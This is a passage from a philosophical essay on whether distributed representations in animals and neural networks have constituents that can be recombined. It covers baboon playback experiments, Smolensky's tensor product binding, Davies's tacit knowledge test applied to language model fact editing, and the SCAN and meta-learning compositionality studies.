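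Failures at these tasks are even harder to interpret. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, adult captive crows that use stick tools skilfully but have never learned to cut tools from pandanus leaves don't start doing so when given the leaves. This might be a gap in what they can think, or they may just lack the technique. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of cockatoos, reports that children up to the age of five failed the wire task and that most didn't solve it until they were eight. Yet a five-year-old can say and understand endless new sentences about wires, hooks and buckets, so an agent can have all the parts of a thought, and be able to combine them, without being able to invent a tool.

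### Baboons and the wrong kind of fight

The playback experiments on wild baboons come closer to Fodor's example of Mary and John. Female baboons live in ranked families, and every member of a higher family normally dominates every member of a lower one. When two baboons quarrel, the dominant one gives threat-grunts and the other screams. Because each animal has a recognisable voice, an experimenter can join recordings to make it sound as if a particular baboon were threatening another, including one that normally dominates it.

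Thore Bergman, Jacinta Beehner, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth (2003) played such sequences to female baboons in Botswana. Some were consistent with the hierarchy, while others imitated a reversal of rank, either within a family or between families. The listeners responded more strongly to reversals between families. The researchers concluded that baboons classify each other by individual rank and by kinship at the same time.

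A small example shows why this is informative. Suppose there are two families of three, with A1, A2 and A3 all ranking above B1, B2 and B3. There are 30 possible threats between two baboons, counting each direction separately, and 15 of them would reverse the ranking. Six of these reversals are within a family, such as A3 threatening A2, and nine are between families, such as B1 threatening A3. If the hierarchy had been stable, a listener that only remembered the fights it had heard would have no record of any reversal. It might be surprised by all 15, but it would have no reason to be more surprised by the nine between families. To treat them differently, it has to take account of who is threatening, who is screaming and which families they belong to.

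This tests a new combination, because the experimenters put familiar voices and types of call together in a way that the baboon had probably never heard. The test also requires the listener to distinguish A1 threatening B1 from B1 threatening A1, which is systematicity in the narrow sense. In a group of 80 baboons, a lookup table would need 6,320 entries to cover every possible threat by one animal against another.

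Rarity could explain some of the result without recombination. If reversals within a family happen occasionally and reversals between families hardly ever do, listeners might react more to the rarer kind because they have less experience of it. But a baboon would still have to keep track of two particular animals' families to recognise an unfamiliar fight between them as the rarer kind.

Cheney and Seyfarth went on to argue in *Baboon Metaphysics* (2007) that baboons have a language of thought. In "A language of baboon thought?", a reply published in the collection edited by Lurz, Camp warns that speculating about the form of thought is risky, and that theorists have too readily assumed that a thought must resemble either a picture or a sentence. A baboon might instead use something like a family tree in which the order of the branches stands for rank. Representing a rank reversal within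 a family would then take only a swap of two twigs, while a reversal between families would mean moving a whole branch. This fits the baboons' stronger response to reversals between families without any need for sentences.

Such a tree has parts that recur and can be rearranged, so Camp's suggestion allows that baboons can recombine some things. The tree can represent who belongs to whom and who ranks above whom, but not that A3 is wet, or that either A1 or A2 is ill. In the same collection, Michael Rescorla makes a similar proposal about an ancient puzzle, Chrysippus' dog. A dog chasing its prey reaches a point where the road splits into three, sniffs two of the roads and runs down the third without sniffing it. Rescorla explains this apparent reasoning by elimination in terms of a map and changing probabilities, with no logical structure.

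The baboons also didn't choose the combinations. A loudspeaker prompted the thought that B1 is threatening A3, so the experiment gives no evidence of stimulus-independence and establishes only the lowest grade on Camp's scale. The bees showed slightly more stimulus-independence, since they turned towards food that nothing in their surroundings indicated, though a dance had prompted them to look for it shortly before.

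### What calls reveal about thoughts

An animal's calls might show the structure of its thoughts more directly. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend (2025) made about 700 recordings of wild bonobos and noted more than 300 features of the situation for each one, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used these features to estimate each call type's meaning, as linguists estimate a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. They could then check whether the meaning of a combination of calls depended on the meanings of its parts.

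They found four compositional combinations, and in three of them one call seemed to modify the other rather than just add its own meaning. A bearded cook is bearded and is a cook, so the two meanings are simply added. But a skilful cook may not be skilful at anything else, because "skilful" modifies "cook". Earlier work had suggested that animals combine calls only by adding their meanings.

The bonobo study is impressive evidence about communication, but it examined combinations that the bonobos regularly use. A caller might have learned each one whole, as a tourist learns phrases from a phrasebook, even if a linguist can detect a pattern in them. Ruling this out would require playing bonobos a combination they had never heard and seeing whether they understood it.

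In 2017, Toshitaka Suzuki, David Wheatcroft and Michael Griesser tested how Japanese tits respond to a new combination of calls. These birds combine a call that warns of danger with one that summons other birds. The researchers replaced the second call with the summoning call of the willow tit, a species that Japanese tits know from mixed flocks. The tits scanned for danger and approached when they heard the new sequence, but responded much less when the order was reversed. They had apparently applied a rule to a combination they had not memorized.

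Even a clear success of this kind wouldn't tell us much about the rest of an animal's thinking. A bird could have a special system for interpreting calls whose results it can't combine with anything else. Similarly, the bee's dance is a compositional signal, because the direction and distance it indicates vary independently and together determine a place, but this doesn't settle whether bees have compositional thoughts. We need the radar experiments to find out what a bee can do with a dance after following it.

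A small repertoire of calls also doesn't show that an animal has few thoughts to combine, because it may have thoughts that it never has reason to express. Chimpanzees that know when to fetch a helper, for example, don't need a call for "the rope ends are too far apart".

### Shared components in the monkey brain

Brain recordings may seem more promising, because they concern the states that produce an animal's behaviour. Sina Tafazoli, Timothy Buschman and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys on three related tasks. In each, a monkey saw an object that varied in colour and shape, and had to report either its colour or its shape, depending on the task, by looking in one of two directions. Across the tasks, there were two different pairs of directions.

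| | Answer with the first pair of directions | Answer with the second pair of directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge by colour** | trained | trained |
| **Judge by shape** | trained | not one of the three tasks |

The researchers recorded many neurons at once and treated the pattern of activity as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. When the object's colour changes, the point moves in certain directions, which make up a "subspace" for colour. The two colour tasks used the same subspace, so a method for reading colour from the activity in one task also worked in the other. The two tasks with the same pair of response directions shared a subspace for the response. As a monkey worked out which task it was doing, its brain passed information from the relevant sensory subspace to the relevant motor subspace.

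We would expect this from an agent that has separate abilities to judge colour and to respond in a certain way, and uses each in more than one task. A mind that worked like a lookup table might instead store "red means look up and left" for one task and "red means look up and right" for another, with nothing in common between them. In Evans's terms, the evidence supports the claim that the same ability is used in both tasks, which is hard to establish from behaviour alone.

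But the monkeys had practised all three tasks at length, so the experiment didn't test a new combination. The empty cell in the table is a fourth task, in which a monkey would judge objects by shape and answer with the second pair of directions. If a monkey with this training could do that straight away, it would have recombined two components that it had never used together. If it had to learn the task from the beginning, the shared subspaces would show only that its brain stored the first three tasks efficiently. Shared subspaces make it more likely that a monkey would learn the fourth task quickly, but they don't guarantee it.

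It is also unclear whether these components are parts of thoughts. The monkey's brain represents that the object is red and which response to make. Recombining these connects a judgement with different actions, which is closer to the flexibility that Evans's rat lacked than to thinking that a new individual is F. Showing that a monkey can do the latter would require recordings made while it applies the same property to different individuals, ideally in their absence.

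Structure in neural activity is therefore better evidence of structure in thought than structure in calls is, because neural activity is at least part of the process that leads to action. But it is strong evidence only when it explains how the animal succeeds with combinations it hasn't practised. The bee and baboon experiments tested such combinations and the monkey experiment measured neural activity, but no study described here did both.

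### What each position may conclude

Someone who thinks belief requires full recombination can accept all these results and still say that the case for animal belief is unproven. The bees combine places with other places, and the baboons combine individuals with ranks, families and roles in a fight. But no one has shown that either animal can combine every concept it has with every other concept of a fitting kind, and Camp's proposal about baboons explains how an animal could recombine concepts extensively in one area without being able to do so in general.

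But these experiments don't show that animals lack beliefs. Bees don't seem to have rejected the lake after all, and crows that don't make leaf tools may simply not know how. Judged by the wire task, five-year-olds would also seem incapable of thoughts that they can easily put into words. To establish a gap in what an animal can think, someone would have to show that it has both concepts and a reason to combine them but still can't, even in a helpful context.

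The evidence most favours the view that limited recombination is enough. If the radar data are right, bees can combine a location learned from a dance with starting points they have never paired with it, whether they have a map or only add routes together. Baboons can interpret a familiar voice in a role they have never heard it take. Both seem to meet Carruthers's weak constraint in tests where the combination was new, which neither the tool-making crows nor the chimpanzees have clearly done. Anyone who also requires stimulus-independence has reason to be more cautious, and will probably find the chimpanzees more interesting than the baboons, because a chimpanzee that unlocks the door is preparing for something that hasn't happened yet.

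A success semanticist who thinks that belief needs no structure can accept the same results. Shared parts are efficient, so we should expect them in an animal that has to find its way between many places or keep track of 80 companions. But bees and baboons no longer look like successful agents whose beliefs might have no parts, so a defender who wants a real example of belief without recombination has to look among simpler creatures, such as Ramsey's chicken or the digger wasp that can't repair its tower. These creatures also have the weakest claim to beliefs on other grounds, because so few of their goals depend on the same piece of information.

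## Whether distributed network states can have constituents

In the monkey experiment, a pattern of activity across many neurons represented an object's colour. Artificial neural networks represent things in a similar way. A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving more weight to some connections than to others, and passes on a signal. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The sentence "the dog is hungry" contains a separate word for the dog, but a pattern of activity over thousands of units has no obvious part that represents the dog.

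If distributed network states have no constituents, networks meet neither the strict standard for belief nor Carruthers's, because both require a believer's states to have structure. Only someone who thinks that beliefs need no constituents could then say that a network believes anything.

### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed networks of this kind as models of the mind. They hoped to replace an older picture on which thinking is the manipulation of symbols, as in an ordinary computer program. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the older picture in 1988. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

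1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. If thoughts consist of symbols, these two thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order, so a mind that can form one can form the other.
4. Nothing about networks as such connects the two abilities, unless the network implements a symbol system.
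5. So networks can at best explain how the brain implements a symbol system.

To support the first premise, they compare learning a language from a phrase book with learning it as a native speaker. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers don't have gaps like this.

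Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same claim about animals. If animal thought weren't systematic, we should often find animals that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but can never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They would bet that such animals are rare. They allow exceptions for shapes and sounds that are especially important to a species, such as the outline of a predator, which the animal may respond to as a whole.

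The fourth premise is easiest to see in a network that has a separate node for each thought. We may label one node "John and Mary went to the store" and another "John went to the store", but the labels have no effect on what the network does. If a connection runs from the first node to the second, the network can infer that John went. The network might have a similar connection for a thought about four people going to the store, but lack one for a thought about three. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, no real mind has such gaps, but nothing in the design of a network rules them out.

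Breaking thoughts into features doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the thought that John loves the girl activates three units, for John-as-lover, loving and the-girl-as-loved. The thought that the girl loves John requires two other units, for the-girl-as-lover and John-as-loved, and a network could easily have the first three units without these two.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about what actual minds are like. They deny that lookup-table minds exist, but they don't argue that such a mind would have no beliefs if somebody built one. A success semanticist could therefore accept their whole argument and treat it, like the argument from efficiency, as a reason to expect structure in actual believers.

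### Four sentences on a list

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the second premise with a small language that has two names, a and b, and one relation, R. These yield four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If R means "is afraid of", aRb means "a is afraid of b".

Suppose we meet many minds that speak this language, and each has all four sentences. The simplest way to store so few is probably a list, and a complete list would supply every sentence a mind needs. But storing sentences in a list doesn't explain why all four are there. If we cross out bRa, the remaining list of three is no harder to store. A list can hold any of the 16 possible selections from the four sentences, so if we only ever find the complete one, there must be some further reason for it.

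Symbol systems are systematic by default because a mind that uses one builds its sentences from parts. Two names, a and b, one relation, R, and a rule that any name may go on either side of the relation produce all four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb). Leaving out bRa would take an extra rule.

Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that the default can be overridden. With three names and a relation such as "introduced someone to someone", there are 27 possible sentences. A designer could stipulate that only a may do the introducing and that only b and c may fill the other two places. The system would still use symbols but would have only four sentences. Symbols therefore allow gaps. The argument is that gaps make a symbol system more complicated, and that anyone who proposes the complication has to justify it.

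The reason for completeness might also lie outside the minds. If one manufacturer had copied the same four entries into all of them, that would be a good explanation without any mention of parts. This is implausible for people, who understand far more sentences than anyone has taught them. It is quite possible for a small network whose training covered every combination, so we have to test small networks, like animals, on combinations held out of their training.

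### Whether the premise about thought is trivial

Clapp and Duhau object that the premise about thought is true of any mind. On their reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn count a person as understanding a sentence if she has the competence to recognise that it is grammatical. Saying that someone has this competence for every rearrangement of the Spanish sentences she knows is informative, because the grammar of Spanish doesn't depend on her. But the grammar of her inner language does depend on her, because nothing counts as a sentence of that language unless she has the competence to use it. She therefore can't fail to be competent in it, and a premise that couldn't be false of anyone gives no reason to think that thoughts have parts.

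The objection works if systematicity is about inner grammar. But the example of the square and the triangle suggests a different reading, on which systematicity is about which situations a creature can represent. An experimenter can describe both pictures and find out whether an animal can learn to choose each one without knowing the animal's inner language. If a phrase-bookish creature had a state for John's loving the girl but none for the girl's loving John, it would not be systematic on this reading. Success semantics offers a way to identify the contents of a creature's states by the conditions under which its actions succeed.

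This means the premise could be false, so it needs evidence. Even with that evidence, a creature whose thoughts were like the entries in a complete phrase book would satisfy the premise, so concluding that thoughts have parts is still an inference to the best explanation.

### How to add two patterns and get both back

Several connectionists thought that network states could have parts too. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that connectionists do without structured representations, since many had tried to build them. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) developed a general method for building them.

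He illustrates distributed representation with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its output for the vowel in "we" is a pattern over units that stand for phonetic features, such as whether the sound is nasal. This output is distributed because each of these units also helps represent many other sounds. The input is not distributed, since it has a separate unit for each letter at each of seven positions.

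Distributed patterns make it hard to represent who does what to whom. Suppose the pattern (1, 2) stands for Ann and (3, 1) for Bill. If a network represents both people by adding the patterns, it gets (4, 3), whether Ann is afraid of Bill or Bill is afraid of Ann.

Smolensky solves this by giving each role a pattern as well. Let (1, 0) stand for being the one who is afraid, and (0, 1) for being the one who is feared. To put a person in a role, the network multiplies each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. The result, called a tensor product, has four numbers here, which we can arrange in two rows. The network then adds the results for Ann and Bill:

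| | Ann as the one who is afraid | Bill as the one who is feared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Bottom row | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |

To find out who is afraid, we multiply each row of the sum by (1, 0), number by number, and add. The top row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), which is Ann. Doing the same with (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which is Bill. If Ann and Bill swap roles, the rows become 3, 1 and 1, 2, so the network can represent the reverse thought with the same people and roles.

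This example is easy because the roles don't overlap. Ann has the left-hand column to herself and Bill has the right. Now change the pattern for the one who is feared to (0.6, 0.8). Bill's contribution is then 1.8, 2.4 in the top row and 0.6, 0.8 in the bottom row, and the sum is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Bottom row | 2.6 | 0.8 |

If we read this with (1, 0), as before, we get (2.8, 2.6) instead of Ann's pattern, (1, 2). The result is Ann plus 0.6 times Bill, because the two role patterns overlap by 0.6.

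We can still recover Ann's pattern by reading with (1, −0.75) instead. The top row gives 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, which is Ann's pattern. This reading pattern works because it gives 1 when we apply it to Ann's role and 0 when we apply it to Bill's. Smolensky proves that such a reading pattern exists for every role in a structure if the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

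That condition always fails when there are more roles than numbers in each role pattern. Suppose that Ann introduces Bill to Cara, whose pattern is (5, 5), and that the three roles have the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The sum has 4, 7 in its top row and 5, 5 in its bottom row. We would get the same sum if a person with the pattern (4, 5) had Ann's role, one with the pattern (7, 5) had Bill's, and nobody had Cara's. No method of reading the sum can tell these two cases apart, because the network has reduced six numbers to four. If only a few people could be involved, we might still be able to work out which of them fit the sum, but in general we can't recover the patterns exactly.

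If the role patterns are random and a network reads each role with that role's pattern, the expected error from each of the other roles shrinks as the patterns get longer. By Smolensky's formula, role patterns of 100 numbers allow about 13 people in a structure before the total expected error is as large as the right answer. With 10,000 numbers, the limit is about 126. He calls this a very conservative estimate, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

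### Distributed and entangled states

Spreading a representation over many units doesn't by itself destroy or entangle its parts. Suppose the role of the one who is afraid has the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and the role of the one who is feared has the pattern (−0.8, 0.6). The state for Ann's being afraid of Bill then has −1.8, 2.6 in its top row and 0.4, 2.2 in its bottom row. Both people contribute to all four numbers, yet reading the state with each role's pattern gives exactly (1, 2) for Ann and (3, 1) for Bill.

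In an entangled representation, by contrast, what stands for one thing can't change without disturbing what stands for another, or a reader can't extract one without some of the other. Three roles in two dimensions produce entanglement that no reader can undo, while two overlapping roles produce it only if the rest of the network reads them badly. In the earlier example, a network that kept reading with (1, 0) would get (2.8, 2.6) for Ann when she was afraid of Bill and (4, 5) when she was afraid of Cara. It would have no consistent pattern for Ann, even though a mathematician with the right reading pattern could find one.

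Entangled states threaten the generality constraint, but merely distributed ones do not. A constituent makes the same contribution wherever it occurs, whereas Ann's contribution to an entangled state depends on who else is in the thought. If the network replaces Bill with Cara, the resulting thought may be about somebody other than Ann. In a merely distributed state, the network can replace Bill without changing Ann's contribution.

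Ann's pattern counts as a constituent of the state if something in the network responds to its contribution. Someone who thinks of constituents as symbols may object that the pattern isn't in the state, because its numbers, 1 and 2, don't appear among −1.8, 2.6, 0.4 and 2.2, whereas the word "Ann" appears in "Ann is afraid of Bill". But a chord contains three notes although no stretch of the sound wave is any one of them, and a tuning fork can respond to its own note within the chord. Smolensky shows that the circuit that combines people with roles can also separate them, by multiplying the activity of the role units by the activity that stores the sum. And if constituents are abilities, as Evans held, they don't have to sit side by side.

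Another objection is that a network with tensor products only implements a symbol system. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, present the original argument as a dilemma in which networks either fail to explain systematic thought or merely implement a classical architecture. Smolensky denies that they merely implement one. In his view, a network satisfies many soft constraints at once, and step-by-step symbol manipulation only approximates what it does. But according to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he accepts that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols and takes considerable ingenuity to produce in a network.

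This matters a great deal to anyone who wants networks to replace symbols as a theory of the mind, but much less to the question of belief. If a network implements a symbol system, it has constituents, and the strict critic has one less reason to deny that it believes anything.

### One cause behind many answers

Smolensky's networks have parts because he designed them that way. A trained network may have developed its own way of storing information, and its behaviour alone may not reveal whether it has parts. In 1990, Martin Davies proposed a test for such cases. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to large language models, networks that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word.

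Davies's test is for tacit knowledge, which falls between two other things. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and consults it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever goes on inside. It has tacit knowledge if it doesn't store the rule but the rule still describes the causes of its behaviour. Budding sets out three conditions for this:

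- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Where several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, a single component of the system helps to cause all of them. Davies calls this causal systematicity.
- The inputs in question have some property in common that brings this component into play.

Her example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might use one internal component to complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in…" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to…", or it might have memorised each sentence separately. Both versions give the same answers, but they should respond differently when an experimenter alters them. Altering the shared component should change all the answers about the tower, while altering a memorised sentence should change only the answer to that sentence.

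Davies himself thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. A network's pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases may have nothing in common that could trigger a shared component. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough if similar inputs then go through the same processing.

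Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected to relying on similarity. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows because "slower than" means the same thing both times. If it only meant something similar each time, we would need to know what kind of similarity makes the inference valid. Both relations being transitive isn't enough, since "furrier than" is transitive too, and we can't conclude that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the fact that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris.

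The tensor product shows how Budding could answer this. The state for Ann being afraid of Bill differs as a whole from the state for Ann being afraid of Cara, but the right reading pattern extracts the same (1, 2) from both. Two patterns for "coffee" could likewise differ as wholes and have an identical component. Similarity between the patterns suggests that they share a component, but confirming this requires examining the causes inside the network.

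Budding's evidence for a common cause comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 tried to find and rewrite individual facts in a language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Certain components in the middle layers seemed especially important. The researchers then changed the weights there so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases of the original sentence and left most unrelated answers unchanged.

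Budding finds this compelling but preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over, and some affected other facts, as one would expect if the relevant states were partly entangled. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits at the places the original method picked out. So the method may not identify where a fact is stored, and a single fact may be spread over several layers.

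This evidence has a bigger problem when applied to the generality constraint, because a common cause behind many paraphrases of one fact is not a common cause behind different thoughts about one thing. A lookup-table mind could store a single entry for the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris and use it to answer a hundred questions about where the tower is, so changing that entry would change all hundred answers. By Davies's standard the mind would have tacit knowledge of this fact, but it still wouldn't have separate representations of the tower and of Paris.

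Davies's test can still be applied to the right pattern. In Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates, the pattern would be all ten sentences with a given name, and the test would be whether the speaker's understanding of all ten has a single cause. The Eiffel Tower experiments tested something other than whether there is such a common cause.

Tacit knowledge also does not have to be belief. Budding sets aside the question of whether it is, but notes that people can use their beliefs in a wider range of situations than their tacit knowledge of grammar. Evans objected to attributing belief to the rat on the same grounds, since the rat's state served only one project.

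### What an intervention would have to show

Suppose an agent can think all 20 thoughts in the household table, and researchers want to know whether it has a constituent for the dog. If it does, altering that constituent should affect all five thoughts about the dog and none of the other 15, much as Evans's speaker would lose ten sentences by losing one word. In a badly entangled network, altering what stands for the dog would also disturb thoughts about the cat.

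Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to work out from a network's activity what the network is representing. Millière and Buckner point out that a successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. They describe better evidence from grammar. When researchers erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a model's activity, the model got worse at choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are".

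An intervention also has to work on combinations that weren't used to find the constituent. Suppose researchers identify a pattern for the dog by comparing states in which the dog is asleep, outdoors and ill. They should then replace it with the cat's pattern when the agent is thinking that the dog is hungry, and see whether the agent goes to the cat's bowl. If the replacement works only for the original three properties, they may have found three separate entries that happen to be near each other rather than a constituent.

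The replacement should preferably be a pattern that the network itself produces when it represents the cat. Meng and colleagues calculated their changes to make the model give a particular answer, and a powerful enough method of this kind might create a new connection rather than reveal an existing one. This worry is serious because edits also work in unexpected places.

Researchers can also check by studying mistakes. Millière and Buckner consider a model that wrongly uses a plural verb with a singular noun. If the model has represented the noun as plural, its internal state should show this, and changing only that part of the state to singular should correct the verb. Similarly, if the household agent feeds the cat when the dog is hungry, researchers could check whether its state contains the cat's pattern, and whether replacing it with the dog's pattern sends the agent to the right bowl.

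Some work on language models comes closer to this than the Eiffel Tower experiments do. Millière and Buckner report a study by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023), who found that on certain tasks models mark a thing and its property with matching patterns that work like tags. The model adds these tags to its other activity, whereas Smolensky's networks multiply. If the model uses the tags to link people to their properties, swapping two people's tags should swap their properties in its answers, even for pairs it has never encountered. That would be good evidence of constituents, at least for those tasks.

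Such an intervention would not fully satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why a mind that can think one thought can always think the other. It can show that a trained network has separate parts for Ann and Bill, but not why training produced them or whether it would do so again. Goodale and Mascarenhas similarly argue that a well-known experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni measured how systematically a network behaves without explaining why.

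## What networks trained on symbol strings and text can recombine

Researchers can test whether a network succeeds with combinations that were missing from its training before they look for parts inside it. This test is better controlled with a network than with a wild-caught animal, because researchers decide exactly what the network is trained on.

### Early tests with held-out commands

In 2018, Baroni and Lake ran such a test in *Generalization without systematicity*, using a set of simple commands called SCAN. A network had to translate each command into a sequence of actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one version, the training commands used "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, but "jump" appeared only by itself. The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". It was like a household agent that can think every thought about Anna, Ben and the dog,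 has just met the cat, and now has to think the same thoughts about the cat.

The networks were nearly perfect when the researchers split the commands randomly between training and test. They did very badly with words that had appeared in training only in isolation, and with commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in training. Baroni and Lake concluded that networks could handle a new command if it differed only slightly from the training commands, but not if it required systematic recombination.

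Other researchers used other tests and got conflicting results, partly because they meant different things by "compositional". Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, therefore proposed five separate tests of whether a network recombines known parts, handles longer sequences than those in its training, works out the meaning of a phrase independently of its surroundings, treats synonyms alike, and favours rules over exceptions. The first is closest to what Evans required. Hupkes and colleagues also point out that a system that treats every expression as a single part with its own meaning doesn't formally violate the principle of compositionality. A mind that worked as a lookup table would therefore satisfy the principle.

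In one experiment that Hupkes and colleagues review, Adam Liška and colleagues (2018) taught networks several small lookup tables in full and then tested whether they could apply one table to the output of another. Of the many networks they trained from different random starting points, only a very small fraction learned to do this compositionally. A network could learn both tables and still be unable to use them together, which is the gap in Evans's argument that the juggling unicyclist illustrated.

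### Practice at learning small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to overcome these failures by giving a network practice at recombination. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, works as follows:

1. A program makes up a small language with four words for colours and three words for operations on colours.
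2. It produces 14 study examples, which are strings of words with their translations into coloured circles, and ten further strings as queries.
3. The network receives the study examples and a query as one long input and has to predict the query's translation. It never sees the rules of the language.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the right answer more likely.
5. The program makes up another language, in which the same words mean different things, and the process repeats. There are 100,000 languages in all.
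6. For the test, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network examples from a language it hasn't met.

The meaning of "dax" changes from one language to the next, so memorising it doesn't help. The network has to work out each word's meaning from the examples it is given.

The researchers gave people and networks the same test language. The colours varied from person to person, but one version could look like this:

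| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | red, green, blue, yellow | dax → red |
| fep | repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki | translate what comes before and after it, then swap the two | dax kiki lug → blue red |

In the study examples, "zup" appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. The query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" uses it in combinations that are not in the examples. The part before "kiki" gives red yellow red, and the part after it gives yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" swaps them, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red.

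The 25 people in the comparison gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time, with the study examples on the screen throughout. The best network got every query right when the researchers took its most probable answer, and 82.4 per cent right when they sampled from its distribution of possible answers.

The closeness of those two percentages is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni also trained the network to make human mistakes. In about a fifth of the training queries, they replaced the right answer with one produced by humanlike shortcuts, such as translating each word as a single circle, and they chose that proportion to match the human results. The perfect score is better evidence of recombination, and so is the result from a second network trained only on the 14 study examples. It got none of the queries right in any of ten runs, and since it had the same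 design, the difference came from the first network's practice at learning languages.

The method also helped on SCAN. An ordinary network of this design got 99 per cent of the held-out "jump" commands wrong, while one trained with the new method got 0.22 per cent wrong. But the second network still failed every command in the test that required longer action sequences than those in training.

Lake and Baroni claim to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but they say their network doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalisation it hasn't practised. Even if the network translated perfectly, its states would not be beliefs according to success semantics, because it has no desires for them to combine with. Perfect translation could at most show that a trained network can have the structure that critics of success semantics demand.

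### What happens when the colours change

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained without the humanlike mistakes. They kept the same study examples but generated 100 new query strings and tried each string with every pairing of words and colours. The network translated 51 of the strings correctly in every pairing, 24 in only some pairings, and 25 in none.

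The 24 partly solved strings are more surprising than the 25 complete failures. A network that consistently grouped the words in an unintended way would still be following a rule, and it would get some strings wrong whatever colours the words stood for. Such a rule can't explain why the network would translate a string correctly when "zup" means green but not when it means yellow.

The researchers looked closely at one pattern, of which "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" is an instance. The network could already solve the almost identical "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". Changing the first word should make no difference to anyone who knows what "blicket" does. Yet the network gave the intended answer in only 1,993 of the 4,320 pairings. At Lake's suggestion, the researchers repeated the test with the study examples in shuffled order:

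| Network's answer | Examples in fixed order | Examples in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Intended translation | 1,993 | 2,785 |
| Fits another way of grouping the words | 1,045 | 934 |
| Fits no way of grouping the words | 1,282 | 601 |

The network was right 46 per cent of the time with the examples in a fixed order, or 70 per cent if we also accept the other grouping. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 64 and 86 per cent. This suggests that the fixed order happened to be a poor one for the network, but the order of the examples shouldn't affect what the words mean.

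Accuracy also depended on which colour "zup" stood for. With the examples in fixed order, it ranged from 16 per cent for yellow to 62 per cent for green. When they were shuffled, yellow was still the worst at 41 per cent, and red was the best at 76 per cent. If the network had a constituent for "blicket", the operation should work equally well on any colour, but the operations seem to work better on some colours than on others.

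All seven words belong to one small language and every query is grammatical in it, so the network falls short of the strict constraint within a single system. Clapp and Duhau could excuse the bee's missing thoughts by assigning its concepts to two separate systems, but they couldn't excuse the network's failures that way. The network does much better by Carruthers's weak constraint, since it can often use "zup" in new combinations.

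Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "fep" so that it repeated a colour some other number of times. The training languages had only included rules that produced two to eight circles. The network couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times, which might be explained by limited memory. It also couldn't learn to repeat a colour once, which limited memory wouldn't explain, because the rule only requires leaving the colour as it is.

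From two to eight repetitions, accuracy fell as the number rose, in line with the longer rules being rarer in training. When the researchers trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training had included both shorter and longer rules. This suggests that the network had learned something closer to a separate rule for each number than a general idea of repetition that it could combine with any number.

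The most striking failure was on a task that required no recombination. The researchers sometimes put the query and its answer among the study examples, so that the network only had to copy the answer, which a lookup table could do. The network's training had included copying, yet the network failed whenever the language contained a repetition rule outside the trained range.

### Coverage and lapses

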